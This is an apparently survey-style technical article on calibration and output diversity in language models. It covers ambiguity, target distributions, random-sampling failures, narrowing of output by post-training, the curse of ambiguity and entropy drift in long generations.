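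Some ambiguity comes from the wording. "When did *The Office* end?" has different answers for the British and American series, and a program can ask which one the user means. In *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), Nahum, Nayman and colleagues have a model list possible readings of a question, group those that mean the same and calculate the entropy of the groups. The model doesn't have to answer any of the readings. This method detected ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for methods that compare answers, and used far fewer tokens. It can't help with the *Frozen* question, whose wording is clear. Such questions may also be harder, since *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty scores lost more of their accuracy on questions with several true answers than on ambiguously worded ones.

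### One reference reply per prompt

A tester who knew the target distribution for every prompt could compare it with the model's, but most prompts come with a single reference reply. The reply "Anna" could come from a population that splits 60/40 or from one in which everybody says Anna. Many prompts are so specific that nobody else will ever write them, which leaves no further replies to collect.

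Testers therefore average over groups of prompts, and very different models can pass such a test, just as Ann's and Ben's forecasts were both perfectly calibrated. Log loss does rank such forecasts, with Ann's scoring 0.69 and Ben's 0.33. But testers can't tell from a model's log loss whether a better model is possible, because the remaining loss could come from real variety in people's answers or from something the model failed to learn.

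Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating the world that the questions are about. In one simulation, hidden factors determine whether a company defaults on its debts, and a written memo reveals only some of them. The researchers add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the memo to get the exact chance of default, which is 12.3% in one example. They can then compare a model's probability with the true one for each memo, without any grouping. They also used the simulations to check the usual tests. An estimate of subgroup calibration error was above zero even for the true probabilities, because the outcomes vary by chance. The researchers can calculate exact probabilities only because they wrote the simulations' rules. The simulations also have yes/no outcomes, so they don't provide a target for an open question from a real user.

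### Four possible targets

The most readily available target is how often each answer appears in existing text, which pre-training already teaches a base model to imitate. Tomov and colleagues found that counts from different text collections gave similar distributions. But writers mention things for many reasons. If an encyclopedia mentions metformin more often than other drugs for type 2 diabetes, this target gives metformin a higher probability, although mentions don't measure how often doctors should prescribe it. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would approach this distribution, even with unlimited data.

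A survey of people's answers avoids that problem but includes their mistakes. If 10% of respondents said that Cinderella appears in *Frozen*, a model that matched them would give that wrong answer 10% of the time. The result also depends on whom the survey asks.

Experts can rule out wrong answers, but they may disagree, and they often list acceptable answers without giving probabilities. Dixon argues that when the target is an expert's or a statistical model's probability, testers must define it separately from the language model's word probabilities. For example, the chance that a patient needs urgent care depends on the medical evidence, and it shouldn't change when a reworded prompt makes the model more likely to write "urgent".

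The fourth possibility is a distribution stated in the prompt, such as an instruction to say Elsa with probability 0.6 and Anna with probability 0.4. The target is then unambiguous, and the tester can repeat the prompt as often as needed. But few users specify probabilities, and success would show only that the model can follow such an instruction. Even following the instruction is difficult for models. According to Hu and colleagues, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure correctly and still fail to produce heads at that rate.

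### Is narrow output miscalibrated?

Hu and colleagues propose to describe many failures of language models as miscalibration of four types.

| Type | What should match the target | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution specified in the prompt |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct |
| Distributional | The spread of valid outputs | A reference distribution |
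| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own competence or of an action's value | Actual success or benefit |

The distributional type covers repetitive stories, stereotyped characters and uniform opinions. Hu and colleagues present the framework as a diagnostic aid and don't claim that miscalibration is the only cause of these failures, but they argue that all four types involve an inability to represent uncertainty accurately. The *Frozen* example counts against this for the distributional type, because a model that always says Elsa may still, when asked, rate Anna as certainly correct too.

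Their paper treats the reference distribution as something to estimate, but someone has to choose a population first. Suppose 900 of the thousand people belong to a group in which 64% say Elsa, and the other 100 belong to a group in which 24% do. The target for Elsa is 60% if each person counts equally and 44% if each group does. The model that says Elsa 60% of the time is calibrated by the first standard and 16 percentage points too high by the second. Interviewing more people would make the estimates of both targets more precise but wouldn't show which target to use.

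The same problem arises in a real case that Hu and colleagues describe. When users implicitly reveal that they are Black and ask for college recommendations, models disproportionately suggest historically Black colleges. Hu and colleagues compare these recommendations with the range a human adviser would consider. Another researcher might compare them with the colleges that Black students actually attend, or those that similar students were happiest with, and could reach a different conclusion about how narrow they are.

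Some conclusions hold regardless of this choice. A model that always says Elsa is too narrow under either weighting of the two groups, and under Wikipedia's 67/33 split. Whether a model's stories vary less than its training text is also a question of fact, but calling this a fault requires judging that variety matters for the task. It doesn't matter to someone who wants the name of one princess, but it does to a publisher who receives the same plot from every writer.

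Hu and colleagues consider the objection that many users want only the best answer. They reply that calibrated uncertainty should still be available from the model, so that designers can decide when to show several options. That is a good reason to want accurate confidence, but it doesn't show that the model's answers should follow any particular distribution. In their ethics statement, they ask for calibration benchmarks developed with diverse stakeholders. This is sensible, because statistics can't determine whom a model should represent.

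### Rewarding a list of answers

A model that gives one answer at a time has to favour Elsa or Anna in some proportion. The usual reward for correctness pays 1 for either, so always saying Elsa costs nothing. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train models to list K different answers in a single reply. With z_i = 1 if answer i is acceptable and 0 if not, the reward is

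R = Σ z_i.

If two answers are the same, the reward is zero. A second version extends RLCR, the method that adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness, by asking for a confidence q_i in each answer:

R = Σ z_i − (1/K) · Σ (q_i − z_i)².

For the *Frozen* question with K = 2, the best reply lists both princesses with a confidence of 1 each. The model no longer has to match anyone's 60/40 split, because the target is now a set of acceptable answers. The model gets a separate reward for following the required format. On questions with only one right answer, it loses that reward if its confidences add up to more than 1.

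The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three kinds of task. DDXPlus contains medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. A modified HotpotQA has one right answer per question but lacks some of the information needed to find it. MBPP consists of programming tasks, and two programs count as different if their code is structured differently. The table compares three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer with a single reply from a model trained to list three.

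| Task and reward | Correct answers per question | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, correctness only | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% |
| Diagnosis, with confidence | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% |
| HotpotQA, with confidence | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% |
| Programming, correctness only | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% |
| Programming, with confidence | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% |

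The lists contained more correct answers on every task, and they took fewer tokens to produce. With the correctness reward, three diagnoses took 677 tokens on average instead of 1,191.

On diagnosis, the accuracy of the top answer fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. The list format may be the cause, since accuracy also fell to 42% when the researchers simply asked for three diagnoses from the model trained on single answers. The reward also counts correct answers in any position, so it does not directly reward putting the best one first. A doctor deciding which tests to order might accept this loss for a broader list, but it is not worth it for a system that acts only on the first diagnosis.

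Adding confidence to the reward made the top diagnosis well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, about the same as RLCR's 0.02. But on HotpotQA, the ECE of the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although its lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time.

The results also depend on which answers the dataset accepts. For one 61-year-old man with chest pain who was coughing up blood, DDXPlus accepts nine diagnoses, including acid reflux and stable angina. Both list-trained models ranked pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, first. It can cause these symptoms, but DDXPlus doesn't accept it for this patient, so the models got no credit for it.

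A model that lists several answers can also be badly calibrated about whether the list is complete. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to find every solution to problems such as scheduling courses without conflicts, then compared each model's stated confidence with the share of solutions it had found. Without extended reasoning, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT models all had an ECE above 78% on the scheduling problems. With extended reasoning, ECE was below 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56% for the open models. Telling a model that there might be other solutions helped it find more of them, but raising the sampling temperature had little effect on the number found or on calibration.

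## Can a language model learn to spread probability over many answers?

A request for a random number specifies the target distribution, so a tester doesn't have to choose one. A model asked to pick evenly from 1 to 10 should give each number a probability of 0.1. The model only has to produce the right probabilities, because the program that samples its tokens supplies the randomness.

### Random numbers

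Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate calls, and it answered 7 in 97% of them. They also asked GPT-4o and five other models for a number from 1 to 100.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Different numbers in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
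| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A model that chose evenly would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 calls. GPT-5.4 came much closer to that than the other models. Forbidding a model's most common answer doesn't help much. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of calls.

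Counting answers gives only an estimate of a model's probabilities. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probabilities directly for open models with up to 8 billion parameters, by adding up the probabilities of the usual spellings of each number. For the range 1 to 10, the most probable number was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of post-trained model and prompt format.

An attacker can exploit such habits. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. If a model did this, an attacker who always targeted the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure would be 99.9%, because the model almost never inspected one of the servers.

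### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o prompts that stated a distribution, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. When it had to produce one outcome per call, it chose A every time. They measured the error as how much probability would have to move to match the target. Over five such targets, the error averaged 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one outcome per call and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or listed many outcomes in one reply.

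The newer models had the same problem to different degrees. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number every time, for an error of 0.80, and GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.30. When they wrote lists of 20 outcomes instead, neither model's error exceeded 0.05 on any target.

This comparison overstates how well the model describes distributions, because the prompt already contains the probabilities and the model only has to repeat them. The lists aren't really samples either, because GPT-4o put the outcomes in nearly the same order each time. It seems to compose a typical-looking list rather than make twenty separate choices.

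A test with survey questions is more informative, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from US opinion surveys in the role of 100 different people, and its pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real results. Asking it directly for the distribution of answers cut the error to 0.22, which is still far from accurate.

Raising the temperature is not a practical remedy. For some targets, GPT-4o's top two logits were more than 14 apart, whereas a 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Shrinking the gap that much would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

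*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, ten models failed the statistical test on all 15, and the eleventh passed only one. The errors were large, although a test with that many samples also rejects fairly small ones. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the samples were typically off by about 0.15, while a model that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.25.

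Models do much better if the prompt supplies a random number. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied the number by seven, got 4.48, and correctly chose the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for evenly distributed digits this way, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for a bell curve. These models can therefore convert a random number into a suitable answer, but they don't give suitable probabilities to their own next tokens.

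### The curse of ambiguity

Some distributions may be hard to learn even before post-training. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue that a next-token distribution is harder to learn the more tokens it covers. They analyse the case where the next token is equally likely to be any of k tokens from a vocabulary of d. Their theory concerns the network's last layer, which computes one logit per token from an embedding, a list of h numbers that represents the text so far.

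| Result | Formula | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts the layer can store, relative to k = 1 | 1/k | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Embedding size that guarantees exact representation | 2k | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Early learning speed, relative to k = 1 | 1/k | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Error floor from sampling noise | (k − 1)/(4k) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

The layer can store only a limited number of contexts because they interfere with one another. To store a context, the layer must raise the logits of k tokens whenever it receives that context's embedding. Embeddings overlap slightly, so each stored context also disturbs the logits for the others. With n contexts, the variance of this disturbance is about nk/(hd). Keeping the variance below a fixed level limits n to a constant multiple of hd/k, so a context with ten possible continuations takes up as much capacity as ten contexts with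 one each.

The embedding size limits which sets of tokens can share the probability equally. Each token can be pictured as a point in h-dimensional space and the embedding as a direction, with the tokens furthest along that direction getting the highest logits. For k tokens to share the probability equally, some direction must put exactly those k level with each other and ahead of all the rest. If the tokens lie on a circle in two dimensions, any single token can come first, but only neighbours can tie for first place. In four dimensions, the tokens can be arranged so that any two can tie for first, and in 2k dimensions so that any k can. An embedding of 2,048 numbers could therefore represent every even spread over 1,024 tokens, apart from the tiny probabilities that a softmax always leaves for the others. Real networks don't produce ideal embeddings, and allowing for that raises the required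 size by a factor of about log(d/k).

Learning starts slowly because each of the k tokens follows the context only once in k times, so its logit rises at 1/k of the speed. After a short training time t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is about

ln(d/k) − t/k.

An untrained model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so its error starts out smaller for a context with many continuations than for a context with few, but then falls more slowly. Late in training, the error for a context with k continuations is about k/t when k is much smaller than d, so a context with ten continuations has about ten times the error of a context with one.

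The last cause is that training text contains only one continuation at a time. Each example raises the logit of the token that occurred and lowers the others, even when all k tokens are equally likely. The logits therefore keep fluctuating around their correct values, with a variance that settles at (k − 1)/(2k). The divergence is half this variance, which gives the floor in the table and approaches 0.25 as k grows. For two equally likely words, the floor is 0.125, about the same error as giving them probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26.

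The formula leaves out the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. In the standard analysis, the fluctuations shrink in proportion to the learning rate, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The floor is therefore more useful for comparing values of k than for predicting a real model's error.

### Testing the theory on language models

Zucchet and colleagues first tested the theory on text whose true probabilities they knew. They counted which word follows each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and generated new training text from those counts. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of this text. To measure ambiguity, they used the effective support size, which is the exponential of the entropy. It equals k when probability is spread evenly over k words and is lower when a few of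 those words dominate.

Among word pairs that occurred equally often, those with a larger effective support size had larger errors. The model consistently gave some probability to words that never follow the pair, which made its output more varied than the real distribution. Larger embeddings and training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words both helped mainly with the ambiguous pairs, which fits the theory. More parameters and longer training helped all pairs about equally. The predicted slow start did not appear, perhaps because even the shortest run was already past it.

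The true probabilities are unknown for ordinary text, so the researchers compared two base models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B, and treated the larger model's predictions as the truth. The smaller model again made larger errors in contexts that were ambiguous according to the larger model, after controlling for how often similar contexts appeared in a sample of text.

A larger model is a weak stand-in for the truth because, by the same theory, its probabilities are least accurate for ambiguous contexts. The two models could disagree more on those contexts even if the smaller one were no further from the truth than the larger. If the larger model also gives probability to impossible words, it overstates how ambiguous the context is. Mistakes that both models learned from similar training data don't show up in the comparison. The OLMo comparison is consistent with the curse, but the TinyStories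 experiment is much stronger evidence for it.

### How post-training narrows output

The curse can't explain why chat models keep choosing 7, because the error it typically causes is spreading probability too widely. Base models also choose much more evenly than chat models. For numbers from 1 to 10, Ansari found a median error of 0.19 for base models and 0.74 for post-trained ones. Always giving the same number would produce an error of 0.90.

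Post-training made the choice of number less even in all 15 pairs of models in Ansari's main comparison, but the favoured number varied between models. For the range 1 to 30, it raised the probability of 17 from 0.03 to almost 1 in Gemma 3 4B. In Qwen3 1.7B, it lowered the probability of 17 from 0.18 to almost zero and moved nearly all the probability to 15. Gu and colleagues saw a similar change in OLMo 3 7B when they asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%, for an effective support size of 9.6. The reasoning version, with its written reasoning switched off, gave 69% to the digit 3 and had an effective support size of 2.7.

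Ansari gave the base models two worked examples in the prompt but gave the post-trained models none, so the prompt format could account for part of the difference. Jang and colleagues ruled this out for two other pairs of base and post-trained models by keeping the prompt fixed and adding the weight changes from post-training a quarter at a time. The error rose as they added more of the changes, and kept rising when they added 25% more change than the released model has.

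They also measured the error after each stage of OLMo-2's training, averaged over five stated distributions.

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on example replies | 0.32 |
| After training on preferred replies | 0.41 |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 0.44 |

Further training alone doesn't narrow a model's output. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by pre-training a base model on trillions more tokens, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20. The instruction-trained version of the same base model had an error of 0.54.

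The effect of preferences is easy to calculate. Many methods aim for the highest average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The best probabilities are then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the reward for answer y. Suppose the starting model gives each number from 1 to 10 a probability of 0.1, and raters like 7 slightly more, so that its reward is 0.5 higher. With β = 0.5, the probability of 7 rises to 0.23, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 0.94. If all ten numbers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the starting distribution unchanged. As with the two princesses in *Frozen*, though, a reward that scores one reply at a time can't restore lost variety.

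Training on example replies uses log loss, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the examples, so it should reduce variety mainly when the examples lack it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) supports this with a study of three lines of post-training for OLMo 3, in which the loss of variety depended on the data as well as the method. Reasoning models lost more variety during training on narrow sets of example reasoning, while ordinary assistants lost more during preference training.

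Making models larger may not solve the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that base models become more diverse as they grow, but the gap in diversity between them and their post-trained versions can widen. A modified way of training on examples largely prevented the loss of diversity, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't have to narrow its output.

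### Calibration Fine-Tuning

Developers can also train a finished assistant to spread its probability over many answers. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width. They compared two kinds of training target.

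A soft target gives the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the task is to pick a number from 1 to 10 uniformly at random, and each digit is one token. The first token should be "1" with probability 0.2, because both 1 and 10 begin with it, and each of the other eight digits with probability 0.1. After "1", the model should stop with probability 0.5 and write "0" with probability 0.5. Training minimises the divergence between the model's probabilities and these targets at each token position.

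A hard target is a single number drawn from the distribution, and the model trains on it with ordinary log loss. Over many draws, this leads to the same probabilities, but each example carries less information, so the hard-target runs used about ten times as many training steps (1,988 instead of 189).

The researchers trained small adapters for 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They used 24 families of distributions for training and kept 12 others for testing. To measure sampling error, they sorted a model's samples, compared each with the value expected at its rank, and divided the average difference by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution. Both methods cut this error by a median factor of two to four, both on the unseen families and on new settings of the training families. After equal numbers of training steps, the two methods' results were statistically indistinguishable.

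The training also affected answers to 102 requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city or animal. Each table cell gives results for the original model, then soft targets, then hard targets. The last column is an overall score on five short tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | First tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability | Different answers per 100 | General ability |
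|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5 / 536 / 194 | 11 / 49 / 36 | 0.68 / 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 / 63 / 39 | 6 / 40 / 30 | 0.72 / 0.68 / 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28 / 289 / 212 | 36 / 73 / 77 | 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 / 86 / 79 | 36 / 19 / 18 | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.46 |

Nine of the 12 models gave more varied answers after training, but the smallest Qwen3 model and both Llama models gave less varied ones. More variety doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, since a request for a random city has no agreed target. It can also reduce quality. On NoveltyBench, which scores replies on being different and useful, GPT-OSS 20B gave more distinct replies, but its score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with soft targets.

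Fine-tuning most clearly harmed arithmetic reasoning. Scores on school mathematics problems fell substantially, especially for smaller models. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers teaches models to give short answers without working through the problem. Mixing in worked problems might reduce the damage, but they leave that for future work. An ordinary random number generator is exact and takes less compute when someone can write down the distribution. Fine-tuning is more useful for requests like the one for a city, where nobody can list all the valid answers in advance.

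### Limits of the model or effects of the reward

The evidence suggests that assistants lose variety in short random choices because of post-training, rather than a limit on what a model can represent. Base models with the same architecture spread their probability far more evenly, and 189 training steps on a small adapter restore much of an assistant's lost variety. The embedding size of a typical model would also allow far more than ten or even a hundred options. Reward is not the only cause, since training on example replies narrows output before any reward is involved.

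Base models have limits too. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their post-trained versions failed on both uneven five-way distributions, with errors between 0.30 and 0.37. Following stated probabilities is harder than choosing evenly because the model has to turn numbers in the prompt into matching token probabilities. In ordinary text, the curse of ambiguity should cause the largest errors where many continuations are plausible and similar contexts are rare. Changing the rewards would not remove those errors, but more training data, larger embeddings or less sampling noise might reduce them.

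The matched comparisons of base and post-trained models on random choices cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Larger assistants show the same narrow range of choices, but without comparisons to their base versions, it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from post-training.

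## Does calibration hold over a long text?

A random number takes one or two tokens, but a story can take thousands. Good next-token probabilities after human text don't guarantee good probabilities for texts that long. During pre-training, the model always predicts the next token of human text, but during generation it continues its own text, so an odd word near the beginning becomes part of the input for everything after it.

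A model with perfect next-token probabilities would produce every text with the right probability, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. For the same reason, maximising next-token likelihood also maximises the likelihood of whole documents, as Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Calibration over a long text is difficult because small errors remain in any real model.

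### How a small error grows

Suppose a model imitates human text perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to pick tokens at random from its vocabulary of 50,000. Once it starts, it never stops. This flaw raises the model's log loss on human text by only 0.001 per token, because the model still gives each human token 99.9% of the right probability.

The flaw is obvious in text the model generates. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose human text has an average surprise of 3.0 per token. Random tokens have a surprise of ln 50,000, or 10.8.

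| Position in the text | Texts that have turned random | Average surprise at the model's own token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.94 |

This example follows a worst case that Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, constructed. They also proposed a test for the problem, now known as entropy calibration. A model p is entropy calibrated if its average surprise at its own text equals its average surprise at human text:

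average of −log p(model's text) = average of −log p(human text).

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. Suppose people continue "Tomorrow we expect" with "rain" 80% of the time and "snow" 20% of the time.

| Model's probability of "rain" | Entropy | Log loss on human text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.545 | −0.220 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.592 | +0.081 |
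| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The model's text is too varied if the gap is positive and too narrow if it is negative. The last row has no gap even though the model has no information about the weather, so the test is informative only alongside log loss. The test also compares averages over all prompts, so opposite errors on different prompts can cancel out.

Braverman and colleagues found large positive gaps in all four models they tested. The largest was for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its perplexity, the exponential of average surprise, was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long texts. These values are equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 24 tokens and about 61 tokens, respectively.

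### What theory guarantees

If a model's next-token probabilities have an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the true ones, the divergences add up to εN over a text of N tokens. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits how far averages over the model's texts can differ from averages over human texts, and the limit grows with the square root of εN. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, summarise this as a gap at step t of up to about

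ε + √(εt),

without constant factors. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.10 at the tenth token and 1.0 at the thousandth.

The constants matter, however. The original theorem of Braverman and colleagues concerns the average gap over the whole text, for a slightly smoothed version of the model with a vocabulary of V tokens:

average gap ≤ √(2ε(N + 1)) · (log V + log(1/ε)/N).

With ε = 0.001, N = 1,000 and V = 50,000, the limit is 15.3. Even completely random tokens have an average surprise of only 10.8, so the theorem rules nothing out for a text of this length.

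Other results are more optimistic, but they need strong assumptions. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), training on log loss can avoid the amplification of errors entirely if the model family contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, there is a limit to how much efficient algorithms can reduce the amplification. Cao and Vempala prove that a recurrent network with minimal next-token loss can continue a human text so well that no test of limited size can tell its next k tokens from human ones. This holds for documents of any length, but a larger k requires a larger network, and the computation time in their construction grows exponentially with k. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real models drift.

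### Entropy in models of different sizes

Cao and colleagues measured entropy calibration in base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia) with between 0.4 and 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. The researchers used 5,000 examples of each type, gave the model the first 128 tokens of each example, and let it write up to 1,024 more at temperature 1.

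Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of a text to the end, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising. In samples from Qwen2.5 14B, Wikipedia continuations with an average surprise of about 2.5 per token were fluent. Those at about 5 or above were incoherent, and those below 1 were either repetitive, such as a numbered list of tropical storms, or copied from the training data.

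Larger models had lower log loss but drifted almost as much. Calibration error was roughly proportional to model size to the power of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger would have about 11% less error on prose and half the error on code. Even with an exponent of −0.1, reducing the error tenfold would take a model 10¹⁰ times larger.

### Rare tokens

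To explain the slow improvement, Cao and colleagues use a very simple model that memorises how often each token occurred among m training tokens and samples from those counts. If it happens to produce a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, and all later tokens come from a distribution whose entropy is higher by an amount C. If q is the chance of producing a once-seen token at each step, the average entropy at step t is approximately

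normal entropy + q · t · C,

as long as qt is small. With q = 0.0001 and C = 5, entropy is 0.05 too high after 100 tokens and about 0.5 too high after 1,000.

More training data reduces q, but how quickly depends on how common rare tokens are. In many kinds of text, the i-th most frequent token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A token that occurs once among m typically has a probability of about 1/m, which puts its rank near m^(1/α). There are about that many such tokens, each produced with probability 1/m, so

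q ∝ m^(1/α − 1).

For the code in the study, α was 1.5, and a thousand times more data would make q ten times smaller. For the stories, α was 1.114, and the same increase would only halve q. When α is close to 1, more data adds new rare tokens almost as fast as the old ones stop being rare.

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
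| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The predictions have the right order of magnitude, but three types of text are too few to confirm the theory, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also requires α to be above 1, so its prediction that error on Wikipedia would grow with more data isn't meaningful. The theory concerns the amount of training data, but the experiment varies model size, and developers often train all the models in a family on similar amounts of text. The theory also doesn't explain why newer families improve faster with size. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families' training data is higher in quality and less diverse.

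Other experiments support the idea that a model's own mistakes make its later output worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in the context. Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma 3 12B considerably, though this works only for tasks that don't depend on the earlier text. According to a summary of that work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were just as susceptible, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Drift in base models is therefore weak evidence about how reasoning models behave on long tasks.

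### Cutting off unlikely tokens

The usual remedy is to lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The table applies these methods to five possible next tokens, assuming that the original probabilities match human text exactly.

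| Method | Probabilities | Entropy | Log loss on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.56, 0.30, 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.54, 0.33, 0.13, 0, 0 | 0.96 | infinite |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.62, 0.38, 0, 0, 0 | 0.66 | infinite |

Top-p sampling prevents the model from writing the last two tokens, although people use them 8% of the time. Cao and colleagues therefore measure variety by log loss on human text, which stays low only if the model gives some probability to everything people write. In their experiments, lowering the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8 reduced entropy but raised log loss. The temperature that closed the gap was similar for small and large models, which may explain why people use similar sampling settings for both.

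With truncated sampling, entropy can even fall over the course of a text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found this in base models and assistants with top-p sampling at p = 0.9. When they replaced the beginning of some texts with random tokens, entropy jumped at that point, as the rare-token theory predicts, but fell again as the model continued. Derailment therefore isn't always permanent, at least when the sampling method excludes most unlikely tokens.

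### One temperature for the whole text

Braverman and colleagues show that a single temperature can calibrate entropy without raising log loss if it applies to the probabilities of whole texts:

new probability of a text = p(text)^(1/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(text)^(1/T) over all possible texts. This is different from using the same temperature at each token, as Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, demonstrate with an example similar to this one:

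| Reply | Original probability | T = 0.5 at each token | T = 0.5 on the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good morning" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "hello there" | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| "hello everyone" | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A low temperature applied at each token favours "Hello" because it is the more probable first word, even though "good morning" is the most probable whole reply. A temperature applied to whole replies takes into account what can follow each word.

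To see why it calibrates entropy, write b for 1/T and choose the b with the lowest log loss on human text. Let A be the original model's average surprise at human text. The adjusted model's log loss is

b · A + log Z,

and its slope with respect to b is A minus the original model's average surprise at texts from the adjusted model. At the minimum the slope is zero, so these two averages are equal. The adjusted model's surprise at any text is b times the original surprise plus log Z, so its own two averages are also equal, which is entropy calibration. Log loss can't rise, because T = 1 is one of the options.

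A temperature applied at each token lacks this advantage. Pre-training has already minimised log loss for next-token predictions that follow human-written text, so the temperature that gives the lowest loss is close to 1. Lowering the temperature enough to prevent drift increases this loss.

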